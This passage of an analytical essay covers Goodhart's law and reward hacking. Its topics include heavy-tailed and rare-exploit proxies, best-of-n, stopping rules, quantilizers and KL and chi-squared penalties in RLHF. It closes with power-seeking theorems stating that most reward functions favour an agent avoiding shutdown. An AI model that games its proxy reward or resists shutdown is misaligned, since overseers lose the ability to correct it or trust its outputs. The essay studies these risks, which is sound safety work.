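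In this case the correlation between M and G still goes to zero. The remaining candidates' proxy rewards are bunched just above the cutoff, so differences in M explain little of the variation in G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore count this as a very weak form of Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls it "benign", which is the better description because the true reward keeps rising.

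### Heavier tails

Normally distributed errors do little harm because very large ones are so rare. Suppose instead that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare a perfect candidate (G = 1) with a worthless one (G = 0). To pass a cutoff m, the perfect candidate needs an error of at least m − 1 and the worthless one needs an error of at least m. When the cutoff is high, the result of selection depends on how much more likely an error of at least m − 1 is than an error of at least m.

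With normal errors, the perfect candidate's advantage grows as the cutoff rises, so selection becomes more reliable. With exponentially distributed errors, the advantage is the same at every cutoff above 1, so the true reward eventually stops improving. For instance, if the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the true reward's, the expected true reward levels off at about 0.97 once the optimizer keeps only the top 3 per cent.

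Power-law errors are heavy-tailed, so extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider errors whose density falls as x^(−β). With β = 3.5, the perfect candidate is 5.7 times as likely as the worthless one to pass a cutoff of 2, but only 1.27 times as likely to pass a cutoff of 11 and 1.03 times as likely to pass a cutoff of 101. As the cutoff increases, the expected true reward first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average without selection.

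Extreme optimization can undo all the earlier gains, but if the error is independent of the true reward, it can't leave the designer worse off on average than picking at random. Under that condition, a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass the cutoff as a worse one, so selection never favours bad candidates.

The point at which the decline starts is hard to predict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between M and G before selection. For ρ = 0.99 this means keeping at least the top 14 per cent. But their examples show that the correlation alone doesn't determine where the decline starts. In two of them the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the true reward's, and the error follows a power law with β = 3.5. When true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and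 1, the decline starts at roughly the top 0.1 per cent. When true rewards also follow a power law, with a lighter tail than the error, it doesn't start until selection is stricter than one in a million. If the true reward has the heavier tail, the correlation tends to 1, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

Maier and colleagues argue that the strong Goodhart law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Designers cannot write down the true reward, so they cannot check the tail of the error, and the error can grow in any respect the proxy leaves open. This is a good reason for caution, but uncertainty about the tail is not evidence that it is heavy. The theorems also cover only particular families of distributions, and most of them describe the limit as α goes to zero.

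Many proxy rewards used in practice have a maximum, so their errors can't be unlimited. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore scales proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and redefines a heavy tail as a high density of responses near the maximum. The outcome then depends on how many of these top-scoring responses are actually good.

### When bad candidates get the largest errors

The independence assumption excludes a case that designers have particular reason to fear, where the worst outputs are also the most overrated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but a thicker tail for worse candidates. As selection gets stricter, the expected true reward falls without limit.

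Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence in two settings. In the first, G and ξ are jointly normal with covariance c, and for a high cutoff m

E[G | M > m] ≈ (σ_G² + c) / (σ_G² + σ_ξ² + 2c) · m.

If the true reward varies more than the error, this fraction is positive for every possible c, so strict selection still raises the true reward. Otherwise it can be negative. With σ_G² = 1, σ_ξ² = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra unit of cutoff lowers the true reward by a quarter of a unit. But then M and G are negatively correlated even before selection, so a small test could reveal that the proxy is bad. Jointly normal rewards never produce a turning point, so a proxy that helps under weak selection also helps under strong selection.

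In the second setting, the true reward is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the true reward is small. In one version, the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x². Candidates with a proxy reward above 20 have an average true reward of about 0.0025, and as the cutoff rises, this average approaches zero, the lowest possible value. If the heavy-tailed error were independent of the true reward, the average would return to 1 instead.

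Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that in this setting a lighter tail makes the true reward fall *faster* as the cutoff rises. This depends on using the cutoff to measure optimization pressure, because fewer candidates pass a given cutoff when the tail is lighter. Changing the tail in their model rescales the errors without changing their order. Under strict enough selection, the expected true reward is about equal to the fraction of candidates kept, whatever the tail.

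### A rare exploit

Heavy tails aren't needed for a collapse. In an invented example, one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit with the highest possible proxy reward and a true reward of 0. For all other candidates, the proxy reward equals the true reward, and both come from a standard normal distribution. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever it draws at least one, and otherwise it returns the best ordinary candidate. The expected true reward is therefore

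(1 − p)ⁿ · eₙ,

where p is the probability that a candidate is an exploit.

| Candidates drawn (n) | Chance of drawing an exploit, p = 1/10,000 | Expected true reward, p = 1/10,000 | Expected true reward, p = 1/100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 | 3.21 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 | 3.49 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 1.61 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

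Success at moderate search is poor evidence about the limit. At n = 100, the expected true reward is 2.48 with exploits and 2.51 without them. As n increases further, it goes to zero if there are exploits and grows without bound if there are none. Ordinary checks of the proxy would not help much. If exploits have a proxy reward of 10, the correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.995, and a test on 1,000 random candidates has a 90 per cent chance of containing no exploits.

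The limit is just as poor a guide to how a learner performs if it stops early. A perfect optimizer always returns an exploit and gets a true reward of 0, but best-of-1,000 sampling gets 2.93 on average, about 90 per cent of what it would get if there were no exploits.

In the last column, the learner's inductive bias makes exploits ten times rarer, so the collapse comes about ten times later and the peak is somewhat higher. Making exploits even rarer delays the collapse further, but only a probability of zero prevents it. Best-of-n would then never return an exploit, and its true reward would keep rising, although exploits would still have the highest proxy reward. This case is the counterpart of Norton's ellipsoid, since the argmax is worthless and the learners never approach it. A standard language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so an exact zero requires an addition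 such as a filter that blocks certain outputs.

The tenfold delay depends on the draws being independent, but reinforcement learning changes the probabilities during training. Once it finds an exploit, it makes that exploit more likely, which could make the collapse happen sooner. But it may also reinforce good ordinary outputs first, making exploits rarer before it finds one.

A designer who can measure true reward might increase n until true reward starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for finding this point, called the hacking threshold. The paper supports the method with a theorem that expected true reward under best-of-n and similar methods has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

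The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the bottom 90 per cent of proxy scores, 1 for the next 9 per cent, 0 for the next 0.9 per cent and 1 for the top 0.1 per cent. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward rises to 0.73 at n = 25, falls to 0.30 at n = 250 and rises again to 0.99 at n = 5,000. The theorem holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. In general, even an observed decline in true reward doesn't show what its limit is.

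### The case for reasoning from the extreme

Scott Garrabrant's 2018 essay *Optimization Amplifies* argues that people should think about the extreme case anyway, because optimization makes tiny probabilities large. A single draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about 0.003 per cent of the time, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly does.

Garrabrant's second example shows that a small error in the objective can have little effect under weak optimization but reverse the outcome under strong optimization. An optimizer draws numbers at random between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner is near 1 about 51 per cent of the time and near 0 about 49 per cent of the time. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 swaps these percentages. With 10,000 draws, the winner is almost certainly near 1 if the objective uses 0.499 and near 0 if it uses 0.501.

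Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization calls for a mathematician's precision. Scientists are good at telling a probability of 0.01 per cent from one of 99.99 per cent, which is enough for most purposes. Under strong optimization, the difference between 99.99 per cent and 100 per cent matters too. In the rare-exploit example, it determines whether the true reward collapses or keeps rising. He adds that he isn't asking for certainty that an AI system is safe, and that experiments are still necessary.

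His examples also show when the extreme is irrelevant. The choice between 0.499 and 0.501 makes little difference until the number of draws reaches the hundreds, and exploits with a probability of one in 10,000 do little damage until the search approaches thousands of candidates. So the argument is strong only when the search is large enough to have a real chance of finding the proxy's worst errors. Designers know roughly how much they search, but they seldom know how rare those errors are. A designer who plans to search a hundred times as many candidates therefore has good reason to study the extreme, even if the proxy has worked well so far.

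## What can be proved about optimizers that are held back?

Designers who don't know how rare a proxy's worst errors are can still limit how hard a system optimizes. Engineers already do this when they stop training early, choose among only a few candidates, or penalize a policy for moving away from the base policy. Several theorems give guarantees about true reward under such limits. None of them assumes a perfect optimizer, but applying the useful ones requires knowledge about the proxy or the base policy that a designer may not have.

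### Why true reward can turn down partway

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains Goodhart drops through the geometry of visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. The visit counts of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a policy that never acts at random. Return is linear in the visit counts, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in this space along which its return rises at a constant rate.

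Karwowski and colleagues measure how much the proxy and the true reward disagree by the angle θ between their directions. They first remove any part of each reward that adds the same amount to every policy's return, which leaves the projected reward. The two rewards rank all policies in the same order if θ is zero and in opposite orders if θ is 180 degrees.

Suppose an optimizer follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the projected proxy, and if θ is less than 90 degrees the true return rises too. Eventually the optimizer hits a face it can't pass through, so it continues along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy return fastest. This new direction may be more than 90 degrees away from the true reward even though the original one wasn't. In that case, the true return falls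 while the proxy return keeps rising.

Even a single choice among three options can produce such a drop. Suppose options A, B and C have proxy rewards of 5, 4 and 0 and true rewards of 4, 5 and 0. The polytope is a triangle, and the optimizer starts in the middle.

| Point on the path | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| C reaches zero | 5/9, 4/9, 0 | 4.56 | 4.44 |
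| End | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 4 |

At first the optimizer takes probability away from C, which is the worst option under both rewards. Once C has none left, the only way to gain more proxy return is to shift probability from B to A, which lowers the true return. The true return starts to fall after 78 per cent of the total proxy gain, so this can happen to an optimizer that doesn't get especially close to the argmax.

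Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain per unit of movement shrinks along the path. Each new segment points further away from the projected proxy, which leaves more room for the true return to fall. They use this to explain why drops become more likely as optimization pressure increases.

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, so it doesn't follow steepest ascent through visit counts. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path, but they don't prove it.

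### How often drops occur in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common drops are by generating many small environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. In each one they drew two reward functions at random, used the first as the true reward, and blended it with the second in different proportions to get ten proxies.

Optimization pressure was varied in two ways. One method gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly and gradually shrinks it. The other makes better actions more likely than worse ones and gradually widens the difference. Both methods keep some probability on every action, so they approach the faces of the polytope without reaching them, and their paths curve instead of turning sharply. In the three-option example, the true return under the first method rises from 3 to about 4.26, then falls to 4.

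A Goodhart drop occurred in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 data points. Drops therefore don't require a specially constructed proxy, but this percentage isn't an estimate of how often designers should expect one. It depends on how the researchers drew and blended the rewards, and it includes drops of any size. The agents also knew their environment fully and computed their policies with value iteration, a standard planning method. Only the imposed randomness held them back, so they were not bounded learners in the usual sense.

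### A rule for when to stop

If the designer knows an upper bound on θ, there is a rule that avoids every drop. Let F(π) be the visit counts of policy π, J₁ the proxy return, and ‖MR₁‖ the length of the projected proxy. Corollary 1 of the paper tells the designer to stop at the first policy πᵢ whose next step satisfies

[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖F(πᵢ₊₁) − F(πᵢ)‖ < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖.

In words, stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the size of the projected proxy. (The pseudocode printed in the 2023 paper has this inequality the wrong way round, and would continue exactly when the corollary says to stop.)

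The reason is geometric. If a step makes an angle φ with the projected proxy, its proxy gain per unit of movement is ‖MR₁‖ · cos φ. The true reward can be up to θ away from the proxy, so its angle with the step can be as large as φ + θ. The true return can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. If the proxy gain per unit of movement shrinks along the path, no step before the stopping point lowers the return for any true reward within θ of the proxy, and every step after it lowers the return for at least one of them.

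In the three-option example, θ is about 21.8 degrees and ‖MR₁‖ is 3.74, so the threshold is 1.39. The gain per unit of movement is 3.74 on the first segment, which is above the threshold, but only 0.71 on the second, which is below it. The rule stops the optimizer when C reaches zero, where the true return is highest.

The rule can also stop too soon. Suppose the true rewards are 5, 3 and 0. This true reward is only 12.5 degrees from the proxy, so the rule has to protect it. Stopping at the same point gives a true return of 4.11, while continuing to the end would give 5.

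Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping in the same environments and found that it removed every drop in true reward. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small. Because optimizing without a limit can give more true reward, they suggest using early stopping when avoiding a drop is essential.

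The researchers had generated both rewards, so they could calculate θ. A designer has to estimate it, perhaps from expert judgements of the true reward or from the amount of data behind a learned proxy. If the estimate is too high, the optimizer stops earlier than necessary, and if it is too low, the worst case can be as bad as with no stopping rule. In large environments, estimating visit counts from simulated runs can also take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

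### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimizers that needs no bound on the angle between the rewards. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative is the q-quantilizer, which the essay *when to use quantilization* defines as an agent that ranks the actions of a base distribution by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

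Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), which the proxy omits and which is never negative. The quantilizer draws from the base policy π₀ but rejects everything outside the top fraction q. An action that survives becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all others get probability zero, so π_q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action. It follows that

Σ π_q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base policy, or 100 times when q = 0.01. If the base policy does an average of $1 of hidden damage per action, the quantilizer does an average of at most $100. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. But if the base policy causes a disaster once in fifty actions, the bound is useless, because the entire top 1 per cent could consist of disasters.

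If the true reward is the proxy reward minus the hidden cost, the bound also sets a minimum on expected true reward. For example, if proxy rewards follow a standard normal distribution and the base policy's expected cost is 0.001, this minimum is about 1.7 for q = 0.1, 2.6 for q = 0.01, 2.4 for q = 0.001 and −6.0 for q = 0.0001. As q shrinks, the minimum rises and then falls sharply, and the best q depends on the base policy's expected cost.

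If the designer knows only the base policy's expected cost, no other way of choosing actions has a better guarantee. In the worst case, all the hidden cost comes from the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor relative to the base policy, so the worst-case cost depends only on that factor. If the factor is capped at 1/q, sampling from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, ranked by proxy reward, gives the highest possible expected proxy reward.

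The same cost bound covers best-of-n. Best-of-n can return an output only if it draws that output at least once, and the probability of that is at most n times the output's probability under the base policy. So best-of-100 also has at most 100 times the base policy's expected cost. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit with a true reward of 0, both best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 return an exploit about 1 per cent of the time. The expected true reward is 2.48 for best-of-100 and 2.64 for the quantilizer.

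All of these results depend on a base policy that seldom does serious harm. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the base policy imitates a human teacher. The teacher may forget to penalize some failures in the reward function, but shouldn't commit those failures often. The drawback is that the optimizer can't take an action the base policy would never take, however good that action is.

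Long tasks weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions in a row with q = 0.01, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. A designer can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, but then the base policy must produce good enough complete plans to choose from.

### How a small KL divergence can hide a large change

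A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base policy, but another policy with the same divergence need not have the quantilizer's guarantee. KL divergence averages, over the outputs the new policy produces, the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has changed. A policy can therefore make one output enormously more likely while adding little to the KL divergence, as long as it still produces that output rarely.

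Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's judgements, then trains a language model to score highly on it. Developers usually subtract from this score, the proxy reward, a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the language model's policy and the base policy it started from. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such a penalty can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy. In that case, for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy whose expected proxy reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the base policy is below ε.

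The proof raises the total probability of all outputs with a proxy reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the expected proxy reward, however large t is. Because the tail is heavy, these outputs were already common enough that the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose the base policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. It then exceeds a million once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A new policy that exceeds a million once in 10,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the expected proxy reward by about 150 at a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats. If the base policy's proxy reward were standard normal instead, the same divergence could raise the expected reward by at most about 0.08.

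If the extreme scores are due to errors, the true reward hardly changes, because 9,999 outputs in 10,000 come from the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although they prove only that the policy ends up no better than the base policy. If the error and the true reward are instead independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected true reward grows without bound as the designer relaxes the penalty.

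The heavy-tail theorem proves only that bad policies exist within a small KL divergence of the base policy. Whether training reaches one depends on the training dynamics, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, a learner that samples from the base policy would need around 10¹⁸ attempts to see one of the extreme outputs. It could still reach them gradually if moderately overrated outputs lead to more extreme ones.

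Kwa and colleagues are more worried about a fixed cap on KL divergence. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it produces an exploit, and how extreme the exploits are. Under the cap, the system can make its exploits more extreme only by producing fewer of them or by making its ordinary responses worse. Once the expected proxy reward is large, lowering the quality of ordinary responses reduces it much less than giving up exploits does. The argument is informal, but it suggests that a learner able to find extreme exploits would gain little proxy reward by continuing to improve its ordinary responses.

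Kwa and colleagues tested whether the rewards from two open reward models are heavy-tailed. One model was based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. The result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

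Sampling can miss rare extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead restrict itself to the top one in 600,000 of the Llama model's outputs.

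These measurements are some evidence that the theorem's worst case didn't apply to these two models. But 16,000 samples give little information about outputs that occur once in a million, and one search may not find the worst exploit. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think that error and true reward probably aren't independent in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

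### Measuring distance differently

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the penalty but changes the measure of distance. Its definition of a proxy is based on how designers choose one. For example, someone who wants shorter commutes might reward a fleet of self-driving cars for average traffic speed, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under normal human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches.

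Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking only when optimizing such a proxy gives less true reward than the base policy. Avoiding reward hacking in this sense is a weaker requirement than avoiding every Goodhart drop. In the three-option example, the true return falls from 4.44 to 4, but they wouldn't call this reward hacking because the return is still above the base policy's 3.

Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between the visit counts of the two policies. With visit counts scaled to add up to 1, and written μ for the new policy and μ₀ for the base policy, this is

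χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀.

Chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio, so it becomes very large when a policy makes a rare event common. The heavy-tailed policy described above has a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about ten billion.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy return minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A bound of this kind follows from a limit on how far averages can shift. When a policy changes, the average of any quantity can shift by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the base policy. The proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. If the proxy's standard deviation is 1, the remainder's is √(1 − r²). A proxy gain larger than √(1 − r²) · √χ² can't come from the remainder alone, so the true reward must have increased.

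This has the same form as Karwowski's stopping rule. It compares the gain per unit of distance with √(1 − r²), which equals sin θ if r is the cosine of θ. Unlike Karwowski's rule, it measures distance from the base policy and guarantees only that the new policy is better than the base policy.

For a single choice with normally distributed proxy rewards and r = 0.9, picking at random from the top 5 per cent passes the test because the proxy gain is 2.06 standard deviations and the remainder could account for at most 1.90. Picking from the top 1 per cent fails because the gain is 2.67 and the remainder could account for up to 4.34. The true reward may still improve in that case, but the correlation doesn't guarantee it.

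Using visit counts instead of action probabilities is a separate change. A robot that takes one unusual turn at the start of a long run may then act normally in a part of the building that the base policy almost never enters. The turn adds little to a penalty on action probabilities, but a penalty on visit counts includes every later state. This change isn't enough by itself, because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails when it is applied to visit counts.

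Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on trained policies in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without a penalty produced less true reward than the base policy did. Penalties on visit counts produced more true reward than penalties on action probabilities in every setting. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and were less sensitive to penalty strength. The results support the method, but the theorem's guarantee does not carry over exactly because the experiments estimated the divergence with a second neural network.

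### Goldilocks' Law

Goldilocks' Law, a result by Marklund and colleagues about restrained agents, shows that optimizing a proxy can help even when the proxy carries very little information about the true reward. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy that carries at most that much information, and a level of optimization pressure at which optimizing it yields a higher expected true reward than V₀, the most an uninformed policy can achieve in expectation.

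Their agent starts from P₀, which picks at random among the best uninformed policies. It then chooses the distribution P over policies that maximizes

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where λ is the optimization pressure. The law needs one condition, which is that some of the policies in P₀ have a chance of being truly better than others.

The proof builds a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent noise. Making η smaller reduces the information in the proxy. When λ is zero, the agent follows P₀ and gets V₀. As λ begins to rise, expected true reward increases at a rate of η times the average variance in true reward among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough λ improves on V₀.

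The improvement can be negligible. Suppose there are two starting policies, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0, and nobody knows which is which. V₀ is then 0.5. With η = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1, even the best λ raises it to at most about 0.503.

More importantly, the proof shows only that a suitable proxy exists. It constructs that proxy from the true reward, which designers can't do, and it doesn't specify how small λ has to be. Someone who already has a proxy therefore can't use the proof to tell whether the proxy is suitable or when to stop. The calculation behind the proof shows a little more: any proxy with a positive average covariance with true reward across the starting policies will help at first. That matches the first segment of Karwowski's path, where the true return rises whenever θ is less than 90 degrees.

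### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier and colleagues argue that designers have no access to the tail of the proxy's error. They call for a limit on optimization, and propose either stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting a model's capacity so that it can't optimize beyond a certain point.

Karwowski's rule is a partial counterexample. If the designer has a valid bound on θ, the rule finds a safe place to stop without a formula for the true reward or any knowledge of the error's tail. But it does not locate the breaking point, where the true return starts to fall. In the three-option example, the rule stops at the same place whether the true rewards are 4, 5 and 0, where the true return is about to fall, or 5, 3 and 0, where it would have kept rising. Because the rule cannot distinguish such cases, it lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward in the experiments.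 So Maier and colleagues are right that the breaking point stays hidden, but they are wrong if they mean that no safe limit can be calculated before it.

Their argument is stronger against the bound on the angle θ. The obvious way to estimate θ is to compare proxy and true reward on a sample of outputs, but a sample of 1,000 would probably miss an exploit as rare as one in 10,000. If it did, and the two rewards were equal everywhere else, the estimated angle would be zero and the rule would never stop the optimizer. A quantilizer is less exposed to this mistake because its designer only has to know that the base policy seldom does harm. That is easier to check for a base policy with a long record of use than for a new one.

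The safety margin that Maier and colleagues recommend requires the same kind of information. The margin must cover the proxy's actual error, so a designer has no basis for choosing its width without some bound on that error. Restricting capacity also requires such information, since the designer would have to know how small the capacity must be to keep the optimizer from reaching the proxy's worst errors.

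Karwowski and colleagues suggest relying less on a single advance estimate. A system could start with a rough proxy, use the stopping rule to detect when the proxy's errors might begin to matter, and then collect more information about the true reward. They only begin to explore this idea. It would require that designers can still judge the true reward of the system's behavior at the stopping point.

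## Do results about optimal policies describe trained ones?

The best-documented dispute over whether optimal policies help predict what trained ones do concerns power-seeking theorems, which give conditions under which agents tend to avoid shutdown and keep their options open. These are not Goodhart theorems, because they involve only one reward function and no separate true reward that optimizing it could reduce. But the first of them assume a perfect optimizer (the argmax idealization), and their lead author, Alexander Turner, later decided he had been wrong to defend that assumption.

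### Why most goals favour staying alive

Some things, such as money or staying switched on, are useful for a wide range of goals. Agents with very different goals may therefore tend to pursue the same things, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best return an agent can get from it:

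POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest possible return from state s, R(s) is the reward for being there, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay put or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The definition assumes perfect optimization because V* is the return of an agent that always chooses the best option.

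*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains its central argument with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. An optimal agent chooses death in the two where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four.

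The same count works for any three different utilities. If an assignment makes death the best outcome, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best. Each assignment that favours death can therefore be turned into two that favour survival.

In larger environments, Turner and colleagues group reward functions into families, each containing all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. They say that most reward functions favour an action if, in every family, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative. For agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited run, they prove that, for any given state, most reward functions make it optimal not to settle there permanently. If shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, most reward functions therefore make it optimal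 to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues stated that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite environments, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex ones. They still expected the main conclusions to generalize, because the field aims to bring learned policies closer to the optimum. They also acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards, so a count over all possible reward reassignments does not predict what will happen in practice.

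### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli show that the count doesn't depend on the agent choosing well. They consider any decision procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and brings about an outcome in a set X with probability p(X | θ). Let A contain death, and let B contain the cherry and the apple. The procedure is retargetable from A to B through n permutations if, whenever θ makes A more likely than B, each of the n permutations turns θ into a parameter that makes B more likely than A. The permuted parameters must be permissible and must all be different. It follows that, among all permuted versions of any θ,

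(number that favour B) ≥ n · (number that favour A).

The proof repeats the Pac-Man count with n partners instead of two. The table gives the probability of survival under four procedures. The Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to that outcome's utility, so it usually but not always picks the best. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with utility of at least 3.

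| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 0% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 0% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

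Turner and Tadepalli state that two-thirds of the assignments make survival more likely than death under all four procedures. For this satisficer, only one-third do, and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds because it ignores ties and no assignment makes death more likely than survival.

The averages are equal because all four procedures respond only to utilities. Over the six assignments, each outcome therefore comes up equally often, and two of the three outcomes involve surviving. An agent that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random also survives two-thirds of the time. So in this example, "tending to seek power" reflects how many outcomes require survival, and doesn't imply that the agent is competent or values survival.

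Some of the restraints that protect designers against a bad proxy therefore don't remove this tendency. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for best-of-n and for quantilizers, but in both cases they assume that the base distribution is uniform over outcomes. If the base policy instead imitates people who almost never resist being switched off, the quantilizer's cost bound keeps resistance rare.

Competence matters again once the agent has to reach the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. They make a similar point with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose the player has five available first moves and dies unless it goes down the ladder. A procedure whose parameter determines which move it favors tends to pick one of the other four and die. A procedure whose parameter determines which final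 outcome it favors tends to go down the ladder and live. The same theorem gives opposite predictions, depending on whether permuting the parameter changes the agent's next move or the outcome it aims for.

### What a training run would have to do

For a trained network, θ is the reward function used in training and the decision procedure is the whole training run. Retargetability then means that swapping the rewards of two outcomes would make training produce a network that pursues the other outcome. This has to be shown for each kind of training, and it can fail. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards in other rooms can't retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much better, to be highly retargetable, and they speculate that more capable algorithms will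 be more retargetable in general. If so, weak learners would be safe because they are weak, which is close to the limit view of Goodhart's law.

Turner and Tadepalli's clearest result about learning concerns a program that tries the five opening moves, records the rewards, and ends by choosing the move that looks best. It stops after a fixed number of trials, so it may never try the best move, but they prove that it is still retargetable from any one move to the other four. This program is a bounded learner, but it treats the five moves alike, whereas a neural network learns some behaviours much more easily than others. Swapping two rewards doesn't swap how easy the behaviours are to learn.

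Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a learner that converges to a procedure with this tendency will show the same tendency after some finite time. The satisficer shows that those conditions have to deal with ties. A learner could come arbitrarily close to the satisficer's probabilities while always leaning very slightly towards death. It would then favour death under four assignments and survival under two, the reverse of the predicted tendency.

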